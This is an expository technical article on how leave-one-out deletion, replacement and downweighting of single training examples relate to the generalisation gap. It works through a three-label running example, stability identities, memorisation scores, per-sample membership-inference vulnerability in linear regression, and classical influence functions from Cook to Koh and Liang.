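# How single training examples account for the generalisation gap: leave-one-out displacement along the training path and classical influence functions

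## The generalisation gap and three ways to remove a training example

The generalisation gap is the difference between a trained model's average error on new examples and its average error on the examples in its training set. The gap is usually positive because training also fits the model to accidental features of its particular training set. The gap is hard to explain for large neural networks. A network with more parameters than training examples can memorise random labels, yet the same training procedure usually produces a model that does well on real data.

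One way to explain the generalisation gap is by the size of the space of functions a learning algorithm can choose from, since a larger space makes it easier to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, instead consider how far the result moves when one training example is changed and the algorithm is trained again. They trace this approach to work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s. If the result barely moves, whichever example is changed, the error on the training set should be close to the error on new data. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a point using the k training examples closest to it, shows why this can work where measuring the function space fails. Its function space is infinitely large by the standard measure, so bounds that depend on size are uninformative. But deleting one example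 only affects predictions near that example, so the classifier is very stable.

Researchers in training data attribution use the same operation for a different purpose, which is to trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. The two uses are connected by how the model's loss on an example changes when that example is left out of training. The loss should jump if the model did well on the example only because it was in the training set, and change little if the model did well because the example shares a pattern with the rest.

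### Loss, risk and gap

An example $z$ is typically a pair of an input and a label. The training set $S = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which nobody knows. The model has parameters $w$, and the loss $\ell(w, z)$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction on $z$ gets worse. Averaging over the training set gives the training loss,

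$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i),$$

and averaging over the whole distribution gives the population risk, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(w,z)$, the expected loss on a fresh example. Let $w_T(S)$ stand for the parameters after training on $S$ for a time $T$. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, define the generalisation gap as

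$$\gamma(T,S) = L_{\mathcal{D}}(w_T(S)) - L_S(w_T(S)).$$

Names vary here. Bousquet and Elisseeff use "generalization error" for the population risk itself, while other writers use it for the gap.

Since $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, experimenters estimate the population risk with the average loss on a held-out test set. The gap is also random, because it depends on the random draw of the training set $S$. It can be negative for a particular $S$, and most exact statements about it concern its expectation over training sets.

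The training procedure also affects the gap. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) compared three optimisers, measuring the gap as test error minus training error. Plain gradient descent and its stochastic version both finished at −0.004. Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, finished at 0.220. Its training error was close to zero, so the gap was nearly equal to its test error. The step sizes were not tuned to make the comparison fair, so these results don't show that Adam generalises worse in general. They do illustrate that the gap depends on the particular training run and can't be predicted from the data and architecture alone.

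### Gradient descent and the training path

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters $w_0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla L_S(w_k),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the procedure is then stochastic gradient descent. The mathematics is cleaner in the limit of very small and very many steps. There the sequence becomes a smooth curve, called gradient flow, which solves

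$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L_S(w(t)), \qquad w(0) = w_0.$$

Litman and Guo derive their formulas for predictions under gradient flow, which is convenient because it is deterministic. The training set, starting point and stopping time fix the resulting model, so there is exactly one answer to what the model would have been without a given example.

The training path is the sequence of parameter values that one run passes through, from initialisation to its end. If the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, every run that converges ends at that point, so the path does not affect the final model. A neural network's training loss, however, can have many low points, and where a run ends depends on where it started, what steps it took and when it stopped.

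### Deletion, replacement and downweighting

The most literal way to remove example $i$ is to delete $z_i$, train on the set $S_{-i}$ of the remaining $n-1$ examples, and compare the result with the model trained on all $n$. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines leave-one-out influence this way, as the loss of the model trained without $z_i$ minus the loss of the model trained with it.

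Replacement keeps the size of the training set. One swaps $z_i$ for a fresh draw $z_i'$ from the same distribution and trains on the resulting set $S^{(i)}$. The comparison now contains two effects, the departure of the old example and the arrival of the new one, and the outcome depends on which newcomer turned up. Bousquet and Elisseeff connect the two operations with a short argument. Both $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ turn into the same set of $n-1$ examples when one deletes their $i$-th member. So if deleting any example never changes any loss by more than $\beta$, replacing one never changes any loss by more than $2\beta$. (Replacement in this sense always means a fresh random draw. Swapping an example for a deliberately altered copy of itself is a separate operation, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, also study.)

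Downweighting leaves the example in the training set and turns down its contribution to the loss. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, one trains on

$$L_S^{\lambda}(w) = L_S(w) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\ell(w, z_i).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\lambda = 1$ the example has no effect. Downweighting is attractive because one can differentiate with respect to $\lambda$. Koh and Liang compute the slope at $\lambda = 0$, where the full model already exists, and multiply it by the change in $\lambda$ needed to remove the example, which avoids retraining. But the slope holds only for very small changes in weight, so using it to estimate a deletion assumes that the response is close to linear from full weight to none.

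Even at $\lambda = 1$, downweighting differs slightly from deletion. When Litman and Guo delete an example, they average the training loss over the remaining $n-1$ examples, each with weight $1/(n-1)$. In the downweighted loss above, those examples keep their original weight of $1/n$. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is, so both methods give the same result when a strictly convex problem is trained to convergence. The results can differ when training stops at a fixed time, because the downweighted loss has a smaller total weight and the parameters therefore move more slowly.

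Writers on the subject use "leave-one-out" and "removal" for all three operations. Litman and Guo use "delete-one displacement" for $S_{-i}$. They prove their theorem about the gap for the replaced set $S^{(i)}$ while describing it as a point's response to "its own removal", and then estimate the effect from an infinitesimal downweighting. *CUPID* (2025), on choosing training data for robots, similarly defines influence by exclusion from the data and then estimates this "leave-one-out influence" with the infinitesimal-weight formula. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, observes that disagreements in a neighbouring literature are usually about which counterfactual is under study and seldom about the quality of the estimator, which seems true here too.

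Some experiments test the operations separately. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects 1,600 examples from a language model's fine-tuning set of 64,000. It then retrains the model with those same examples deleted, with their weight doubled, or with their responses rewritten in one of two opposite directions. This separates the effect of the choice of examples from the effect of each operation.

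### What stays the same when training is rerun

"Train again without $z_i$" has one meaning under gradient flow, but stochastic training requires more decisions, above all about what happens to the random initialisation and the order of the batches. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a method for attribution at scale, picked 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen examples, 2,550 runs in all. Removing an example reduced its batch from eight examples to seven and left every later batch unchanged.

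Removing one example often has a smaller effect than changing the random seed. An experiment with a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) used independent seeds for the full and reduced training sets. The spread of outcomes looked nearly the same whichever example was missing, and in single runs the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. Averages over many seeds did differ slightly depending on which example was deleted, and the predictions captured those differences. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) accordingly uses an expected leave-one-out score, the average effect of a deletion. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of training runs that grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. Doing so for all $n$ training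 examples multiplies that number by $n$.

When we remove a training example, we also assume that the other examples stay the same. In reinforcement learning they may well change, because the learner's current behaviour determines what data it collects next. Rege shows that we can then either replay the recorded later data to the learner trained without the example, or let that learner collect its own data. Rege also constructs a case in which the effects measured in these two ways have opposite signs. The two effects are the same for a fixed training set, which is the setting of Litman and Guo's theory.

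### A running example

Suppose the model is a single constant $w$, which serves as the prediction for every example, and the training set consists of three labels: 1, 2 and 6. The loss is half the squared error, so

$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{3}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-6)^2\right],$$

and training is gradient flow from $w = 0$. At convergence $w = 3$, the mean of the labels. Delete the 6 and the same procedure converges to $w = 1.5$, the mean of 1 and 2.

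Replacing the 6 would substitute a fresh label, and the result would depend on that label. Downweighting the 6 would multiply its term by $1 - \lambda$ and leave the other two terms unchanged. The problem is strictly convex and small enough to solve by hand, which makes it useful for checking each formula. However, a run that continues to convergence reaches the same solution whatever path it takes, so the path affects the result only if training stops early.

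### An example's effect on itself and on others

Removing one example changes the model, and we can measure the effect at any data point. Removing the 6 moves the constant from 3 to 1.5. The loss on the 6 rises because the prediction is now further from it, while the losses on the 1 and the 2 fall.

Self-influence is the effect of a training example on the model's loss at that same example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that some researchers call it memorisation, a fitting term since a large value means that the model predicts the example well mainly because it was in the training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff also separate this effect from the effect on new points when they define stability. Their "hypothesis stability" measures the average change in loss at a fresh point after a deletion, and their "pointwise hypothesis stability" measures the change at the deleted point.

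Attribution research mostly concerns the effects of training examples on other examples. Koh and Liang, for instance, ask which training images are responsible for the prediction on a test image, and an image can help or harm. For the generalisation gap, the relevant quantity is self-influence, the effect of downweighting an example on the loss at that same example, because the gap compares the loss on examples the model trained on with the loss on examples it did not. The effects between all pairs of examples form an $n \times n$ table, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the effect on the loss at example $i$ of downweighting example $j$. Litman and Guo call the whole table the "self-influence matrix", but only its diagonal entries are self-influences as defined here.

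The displacement of an example is the change in the model's prediction at that example when someone deletes or replaces it and reruns training. A displacement has a direction, and its effect on the loss depends on the loss function and on how wrong the prediction already was.

### The claim about the path

Litman and Guo claim that the displacements of the training examples, carried along the path that training actually took, average to the generalisation gap. Classical influence functions, they write, "linearize a Hessian and lose the path". The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the classical formula evaluates it only at the trained weights. Litman and Guo instead use an operator that accumulates how training moves a prediction over the whole run. They say their result generalises the influence functions of Cook and Weisberg and of Koh and Liang, and stays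 exact even when a network's internal features change substantially during training.

Displacements are changes in predictions and the gap is a difference between losses, so the first half of the assertion cannot be literally right. The changes in loss that the displacements cause do average to the gap, but only in expectation over training sets, and Litman and Guo prove this for replacement. The rest of the assertion can be tested in parts. A model trained without an example follows its own path, so the recorded path may not contain the displacement. It is also unclear how often the classical formula misses anything important by ignoring the path, since the path makes no difference in a convex problem at convergence. An exact identity is of limited use to anyone who cannot compute it, so the versions that need less computation must be compared with real retraining.

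## Why the average effect of replacing one example equals the expected gap

Suppose we replace each training example $z_i$ in turn with a fresh draw $z_i'$ and retrain on $S^{(i)}$. The loss at $z_i$ will usually be higher for the retrained model, which never saw that example. Litman and Guo prove that these rises average to the expected generalisation gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(T,S)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i\big)-\ell\big(w_T(S),z_i\big)\Big].$$

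The expectation is over both the training set and the fresh draws. The only substantive assumption is that all the examples, training and fresh, are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### The proof

For the model trained on $S$, $z_i'$ is a fresh example, so for every $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_{\mathcal{D}}(w_T(S)) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_T(S),z_i').$$

Now exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Together, $S$ and $z_i'$ are $n+1$ independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, so their joint distribution stays the same when two of them trade places. The exchange turns the training set $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and the test point $z_i'$ into $z_i$. Therefore

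$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_T(S),z_i') = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i).$$

This holds for every $i$, so it also holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_{\mathcal{D}}(w_T(S)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_T(S^{(i)}),z_i).$$

The expected training loss is, by definition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_S(w_T(S)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_T(S),z_i),$$

and subtracting the last line from the one before it gives the identity.

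The exchange is the only nontrivial step. The retrained model is fitted without $z_i$, so $z_i$ is a fresh example for that model.

The argument doesn't depend on what happens during training, so the identity holds for any architecture and optimiser, provided the expected losses are finite. The loss in the identity can also differ from the training loss, so one can train a classifier on a smooth loss and apply the identity to its error rate. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* uses the same exchange for a learner with a random seed that both runs share. The two runs could also use different seeds, because the identity involves only averages, but the individual differences would be noisier. Training must include every choice that depends on the data. If someone picks the stopping time by looking at $S$, they must pick it again for $S^{(i)}$.

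### From displacement to loss

Litman and Guo also write the rise in loss in terms of the displacement, by integrating the slope of the loss along the straight line from the old prediction to the new one. For half the squared error this takes one line. If $e_i$ is the original prediction minus the label and $\Delta_i$ is the displacement, the rise is

$$e_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i^2.$$

In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6, deleting the 6 gives $e_i=3-6=-3$ and $\Delta_i=1.5-3=-1.5$, so the loss on that example rises by $4.5+1.125$, or about 5.63.

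We can check the identity by hand with the same formula, using as the model the mean of $n$ labels drawn from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing label $y_i$ by $y_i'$ moves the mean by $(y_i'-y_i)/n$. On average, the term $e_i\Delta_i$ is $\sigma^2(n-1)/n^2$ and the term $\frac12\Delta_i^2$ is $\sigma^2/n^2$, so their sum is $\sigma^2/n$. We can also compute the gap directly. The population risk is $\frac12\sigma^2(1+\frac1n)$ on average, because the mean of the labels differs from the true mean. The training loss is $\frac12\sigma^2(1-\frac1n)$ on average, because the mean of the labels is closer to those labels than the true mean is. The difference is also $\sigma^2/n$.

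Three labels are too few to estimate their variance reliably, but the usual sample estimate for 1, 2 and 6 is 7, which gives an expected gap of $7/3$, or about 2.33.

The equality depends on the examples being independent, and many real datasets contain near-copies of documents and images. Suppose every label appears twice in the training set. The model is still the mean of three independent labels, so the expected gap is still 2.33. But replacing one copy leaves the other in place, so the average rise in loss is only 0.97, less than half of the gap.

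### Deletion measures a smaller learner

When we delete $z_i$, the remaining $n-1$ examples are independent of it. The loss at $z_i$ is then a fair sample of the population risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. Litman and Guo state this as a lemma,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w_T(S_{-i}),z_i)\right]=\mathbb{E}\,L_{\mathcal{D}}(w_T(S_{n-1})),$$

where $S_{n-1}$ is a training set of $n-1$ independent draws. They prove the same for any number $k$ of held-out examples, with $n-k$ in place of $n-1$, which covers every form of cross-validation.

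Write $R_n$ for the expected population risk after training on $n$ examples. Subtracting the expected training loss from both sides of the lemma gives

$$\text{average rise under deletion} = \text{expected gap} + (R_{n-1}-R_n).$$

Deletion therefore overstates the gap by whatever the learner loses from having one example fewer.

In the running example, the losses on the deleted labels are 4.5, 1.125 and 10.125, which average 5.25. Under the original model, the losses on the same labels are 2, 0.5 and 4.5, which average 2.33. Deletion therefore raises the loss by 2.92 on average, compared with an expected gap of 2.33. (The number 2.33 appears twice because the expected training loss happens to equal the expected gap when there are three examples.) The difference of 0.58 is the fall in expected test loss from two examples to three, from 5.25 to 4.67 when the variance is 7.

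For the mean of $n$ labels, this difference is a fraction $1/(2(n-1))$ of the gap, which is a quarter at $n=3$ but only 0.05% at $n=1{,}001$. For a large training set, the choice between deletion and replacement should hardly affect the average, as long as the test loss changes smoothly with the amount of data. The difference can also be negative, in which case deletion understates the gap, because some models get worse with more data, typically when they have only just enough parameters to fit the training set.

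### What is old in the theorem, and what is new

The identity is much older than 2026. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(S),z_i')-\ell(w(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big]$$

for every $i$. This version measures the loss at the newcomer instead of at the example that left, and exchanging the two names turns it into Litman and Guo's. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives both versions in one short proof. Bousquet and Elisseeff's lemma also contains the result on deletion. They assumed a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, but neither assumption is essential: averaging over $i$ takes care of the order, and averaging over seeds takes care of the randomness.

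The base form of the theorem is a 24-year-old identity that holds for any training procedure. Litman and Guo add a formula that assumes gradient flow and expresses the displacement as a difference between an integral along the training path for $S$ and one along the path for $S^{(i)}$.

Earlier writers mostly wanted upper bounds on the gap, which require a limit on how far a model can move. Bousquet and Elisseeff recount that Rogers and Wagner showed in 1978 that an algorithm's sensitivity to deleting a point limits the variance of its leave-one-out error. Bousquet and Elisseeff's own strongest notion, uniform stability, is the largest change in loss at any point when any example is deleted from any training set. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a bound on the largest change from a replacement also bounds the expected gap.

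The worst replacement can have a much larger effect than a typical one. If the labels in the running example can lie between 0 and 6, the worst replacement turns the training set 6, 6, 6 into 6, 6, 0. The constant falls from 6 to 4, and the loss on a test label of 0 changes by 10, more than four times the expected gap of 2.33.

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and colleagues, 2010) gives another case, besides nearest-neighbour classifiers, where stability bounds the generalisation gap and the size of the function space is no help. It constructs a convex problem with infinitely many coordinates, in which each example reveals a random half of them. However large the training set, there is almost surely a coordinate that no example reveals. The model with the lowest training loss then has a population risk of at least 0.5, although the best possible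 is at most 0.01. Adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters makes the problem learnable. The proof replaces one example and shows that the loss at any point changes by at most $4L^2/(\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss and $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the parameters. The paper also defines a weaker notion of stability, closest to the identity, that averages over replacements. This average stability is now standard enough to have its own section in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory.

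Hardt, Recht and Singer applied stability analysis to stochastic gradient descent in *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (2016). As *PRBench* (2025) states their theorem, the expected gap of an $\varepsilon$-stable algorithm is below $\varepsilon$, where the expectation also covers the randomness of training. They found that a shorter run gives any one example less opportunity to change the model.

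Lei and Ying (2020) measured the movement of the parameters instead of the loss. Their quantity $\epsilon_{avg}^2$ is the average squared distance between the weights trained on $S$ and those trained on $S^{(i)}$. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses their bound, which for a non-negative loss of curvature at most $\beta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\frac{\beta}{\zeta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{training loss}]+\frac{\beta+\zeta}{2}\,\epsilon_{avg}^2,$$

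for any positive $\zeta$. In the running example $\beta$ is 1 and $\epsilon_{avg}^2$ is $2\sigma^2/9$, or 1.56. The best choice of $\zeta$ gives a bound of 3.47. That is above the true 2.33 but much better than 10, since the bound averages over replacements.

Litman and Guo object that stability bounds need global Lipschitz constants, meaning limits like $L$ that hold everywhere in parameter space, and that nobody has these for the nonconvex losses of neural networks. The objection is fair for bounds that rely on such constants, but it doesn't apply to the identity, which isn't a bound and needs no constants.

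### Does an example contribute its rise in loss to the gap?

The identity does not fully justify the word "contribution" in Litman and Guo's description of the displacement as controlling "each training point's contribution to the generalization gap". That reading is natural because the identity equates the gap with a sum over examples.

If the algorithm ignores the order of its examples, all $n$ terms in the sum are equal, because each is an expectation over a random example in position $i$. To distinguish the effects of individual examples, we have to either fix the example and average over everything else or look at one particular training set.

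However, the identity no longer holds for a single training set. Suppose the labels 1, 2 and 6 come from a distribution with mean 3 and variance 7. The trained constant of 3 then has a population risk of 3.5 and a training loss of 2.33, so the actual gap is 1.17. This is half the expected gap because the sample mean happens to equal the true mean.

| Label | Training loss | Rise after deletion | Average rise after replacement | Population risk minus training loss |
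|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.94 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 5.63 | 3.89 | −1.00 |
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.92 | 2.20 | 1.17 |

The average rise over all possible replacements is 2.20, while the actual gap is 1.17 and the expected gap is 2.33. The three agree only when we also average over training sets.

The last column divides up the gap differently, by comparing the loss on each example with the population risk of the same model, and it needs no retraining. Its entries average to the actual gap for every training set, while those in the replacement column do not. Yet the two columns rank the three labels in opposite orders. The last column puts the 6 last because the model fits it badly, even though including the 6 moves the model most. So averaging to the gap isn't enough to make the entries contributions. Replacement seems closer to what people mean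 by "contribution", because it compares two models whose training sets differ only in that example. But that is an argument about causes, and it doesn't follow from the identity.

The expected gap can be divided among examples in other ways. Bousquet and Elisseeff's version of the identity has the same total but assigns each term to the replacement example. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, would average the effect of adding an example over smaller training sets of every size. These methods can disagree badly when the training set contains duplicates, since each copy seems unimportant as long as the other remains.

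Individual terms can also be negative. If a 9 replaces the 6, the constant rises from 3 to 4 and the loss on the 6 falls by 2.5, even though the model no longer trains on it. An unusual learner can even have a negative expected gap. For example, one that predicts minus the mean of its labels has an expected gap of $-\sigma^2/n$.

To say anything about a single training set, one has to limit the size of the changes and not just their average. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005) describe generalisation bounds as a matter of controlling both the bias and the variance of an estimate of the error. In those terms, the identity gives the bias of the training loss as an estimate of the population risk, and leaves the variance open. For losses between 0 and $M$, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that

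$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)^2\big]\le\frac{M^2}{2n}+3M\,\mathbb{E}\big|\ell(w(S),z_i)-\ell(w(S^{(i)}),z_i)\big|.$$

The second term uses the absolute value of the change in loss that appears in the identity, so increases and decreases can't cancel. The first term remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data, because the training loss is still an average over a finite sample.

### Memorisation scores

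Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* and Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, both from 2020, used leave-one-out self-influence to define memorisation. The memorisation score of a training example is the probability that the model labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a classifier labels an image correctly in 95% of runs with the image and 20% of runs without it, the score is 0.75.

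If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, an example's memorisation score equals the expected rise in loss on that example when it is deleted from the training set. The deletion formula therefore applies, so the average memorisation score over examples and training sets equals the expected gap in accuracy plus the accuracy that the learner gains from its last example.

Removing the examples with high scores would probably shrink the gap, but it might make the model worse. Feldman argues that memorisation is necessary for good generalisation when the data has a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that each appear only once or twice. A model that memorises its only picture of a rare bird has a large self-influence at that picture, and may also recognise the next such bird. Likewise, in the running example, the 6 has the largest self-influence of the three labels, but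 deleting it raises the population risk from 3.5 to 4.63.

### The gap of one example in linear regression

Fixing one example and averaging over the rest gives an exact formula in at least one case. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, study linear regression with $p$ features. They hold one example $(x_i,y_i)$ fixed and draw the other $n-1$ at random, with Gaussian features of covariance $\Sigma$ and labels that are a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They are interested in membership inference, a privacy attack that predicts whether an example was in the training set, usually from how low the model's loss on it is. The attack therefore works best on examples whose loss would rise most if they were deleted from the training set.

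Two properties of the fixed example matter. One is its structural error $\varepsilon_i$, the distance between its label and the true linear function. The other is its population leverage $\bar h_i=x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i$, which measures how unusual its features are. Unlike ordinary leverage, this number can exceed 1. For $n-p>4$, the expected rise in loss under deletion is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell_i]=\mathbb{E}_{V}\left[\left(\varepsilon_i^2+\sigma^2\frac{\bar h_i}{V}\right)\frac{\bar h_i(2V+\bar h_i)}{(V+\bar h_i)^2}\right],$$

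where $V$ is a chi-squared random variable with $n-p$ degrees of freedom, so that it is usually close to $n-p$. The first factor is the expected squared error at $x_i$ of a model that did not train on the example. The second is the share of that error which disappears when the model does train on it. The second factor follows from a classical fact about linear regression, that deleting an example divides its prediction error by one minus its ordinary leverage.

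When $n$ is much larger than $p$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\ell_i]\approx\frac{2\varepsilon_i^2\,\bar h_i}{n-p}.$$

An example with twice the leverage and twice the structural error of another therefore has about eight times the gap. At this order, an example needs both unusual features and a surprising label to have a gap. An example exactly on the true line still has a positive gap, because noise in the other labels pulls the model away from the line, but this effect shrinks with the square of $n-p$.

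The approximation also agrees with the running example. Over random examples, $\bar h_i$ averages $p$ and $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, so the approximation gives an average of $2\sigma^2p/(n-p)$. Dorseuil and colleagues use the squared error without the factor of one half, so the average is $\sigma^2p/(n-p)$ in the units of the running example. With a single parameter and many examples, this is very nearly $\sigma^2/n$.

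For neural networks the formula is not exact. Dorseuil and colleagues treated the last layer of a single trained network as a linear model and computed scores from its leverages and prediction errors. They compared these scores with LiRA, an attack for which they trained 200 reference models on random halves of the data. For a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the top 5% of examples by score included about 63% of the 1% most exposed to LiRA. The top 5% by training loss included 54%. The scores beat the training loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a text classifier that had learned very little, with only its last layer trainable.

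The scores were worse at finding the examples most exposed to another attack, RMIA, especially in regression. Dorseuil and colleagues attribute this to the difference between replacement and deletion, since RMIA compares the target with another example that could have taken its place, while their scores estimate the effect of deleting it. They also warn against simply deleting the exposed examples, because this often exposes others that were previously safe, which Carlini and colleagues (2022) named the privacy onion effect.

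## Classical influence functions from Cook to Koh and Liang

Linear regression is one of the few models in which we can compute the exact effect of deleting an example without retraining. Dorseuil and colleagues relied on the fact that deletion divides the example's prediction error by one minus its leverage. This result takes only a few lines to derive. The influence functions that researchers now apply to neural networks approximate the effect of deletion in models that have no exact formula for it.

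### Deleting an example from a linear regression

Linear regression predicts a label $y_i$ from a vector $x_i$ of $p$ features as $x_i^\top w$, with the coefficients $w$ that minimise the sum of squared errors. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the feature vectors and the vector $y$ holds the labels, the solution is

$$\hat w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

This is linear in the labels. Raising $y_i$ by one unit, with everything else fixed, raises the prediction at $x_i$ by

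$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,$$

which is the leverage of example $i$. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features. The $n$ leverages add up to $p$, so the average leverage is $p/n$.

Now let $\hat w_{-i}$ be the solution without example $i$. Suppose that we keep the example but change its label to $x_i^\top\hat w_{-i}$, the prediction of the model that never saw it. That model already fits the other $n-1$ examples as well as possible, and it fits the altered example perfectly, so it is also the least-squares solution for the altered training set. Deleting an example is therefore equivalent to changing its label by a particular amount, and the prediction at $x_i$ moves by $h_i$ times that amount:

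$$x_i^\top\hat w-x_i^\top\hat w_{-i}=h_i\,(y_i-x_i^\top\hat w_{-i}).$$

Write $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat w$ for the ordinary residual. Rearranging gives the deleted residual, the error at $x_i$ of the model trained without it:

$$y_i-x_i^\top\hat w_{-i}=\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The same change of label gives the movement of the coefficients,

$$\hat w_{-i}-\hat w=-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}.$$

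In the running example, with labels 1, 2 and 6, the only feature is the constant 1, so every leverage is $1/3$. The example with label 6 has residual 3 and deleted residual $3/(2/3)=4.5$, which is the distance from 6 to 1.5, the mean of the other two labels. The formula fails only when the leverage is 1, because the remaining examples then do not determine all the coefficients.

### Cook's distance

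Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, obtained the same result by updating the inverse matrix after the loss of one row. Statisticians at the time looked for troublesome data points by examining residuals and leverages separately, and it was unclear how to weigh one against the other. Cook's distance combines them:

$$D_i=\frac{(\hat w_{-i}-\hat w)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat w_{-i}-\hat w)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

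Here $s^2$ is the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-p$, and $t_i=r_i/(s\sqrt{1-h_i})$ is the studentised residual, the residual divided by its standard error. The numerator of the first expression is the sum of the squared changes in all $n$ predictions.

Cook chose this scaling because it matches the usual confidence region for the coefficients. If $D_i$ equals the median of the F distribution with $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom, deleting the example moves the estimate to the edge of the 50% region. For an uncomplicated analysis, deleting any single example should leave the estimate well within roughly the 10% region. The 6 in the running example has a distance of 0.96, so deleting it moves the estimate to the edge of the 57% region.

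A large distance can come from high leverage, a large residual, or a combination of the two. Cook gives four hypothetical points with leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and studentised residuals of 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2. All four have the same distance, although only the last two have residuals large enough to look like outliers. In a real dataset on employment from 1947 to 1962, the year with the greatest distance was 1951. Both older checks would have missed it, since 1956 had the largest studentised residual and 1962 the largest leverage.

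Cook also proves a result about self-influence in linear regression. Deleting an example changes the prediction at that example (its displacement) at least as much as it changes the prediction at any other point, when each change is divided by the standard error of that prediction.

Cook's deletion formula involves no approximation, so Litman and Guo's remark that classical influence functions "linearize a Hessian" does not fit it. The remark does fit the derivative with respect to an example's weight, which Koh and Liang credit to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). The two results are closely related and share a name, which is probably why people conflate them.

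### From omitting an observation to lowering its weight

The derivative has another origin in the jackknife, which estimates the variance or bias of a statistic by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, gave the observation slightly less weight than the others instead of omitting it, and took the limit as the difference went to zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative, which describes the effect of adding a tiny amount of probability at a chosen point. This influence curve is bounded for the median but not for the mean, where it equals the distance from the point to the mean. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in least squares, as with the mean, a single outlier can move the fitted coefficients arbitrarily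 far. If one minimises the median of the squared errors instead of their average, about half of the data must be outliers to have this effect.

### Koh and Liang's formula

Koh and Liang brought the derivative to machine learning in 2017. In the notation used for downweighting, let $w(\lambda)$ minimise $L_S(w)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\ell(w,z_i)$, so that $w(0)=\hat w$ is the trained model. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for every $\lambda$

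$$\nabla L_S(w(\lambda))-\frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla\ell(w(\lambda),z_i)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\Big[\nabla^2L_S(w(\lambda))-\frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla^2\ell(w(\lambda),z_i)\Big]\frac{dw}{d\lambda}=\frac1n\nabla\ell(w(\lambda),z_i).$$

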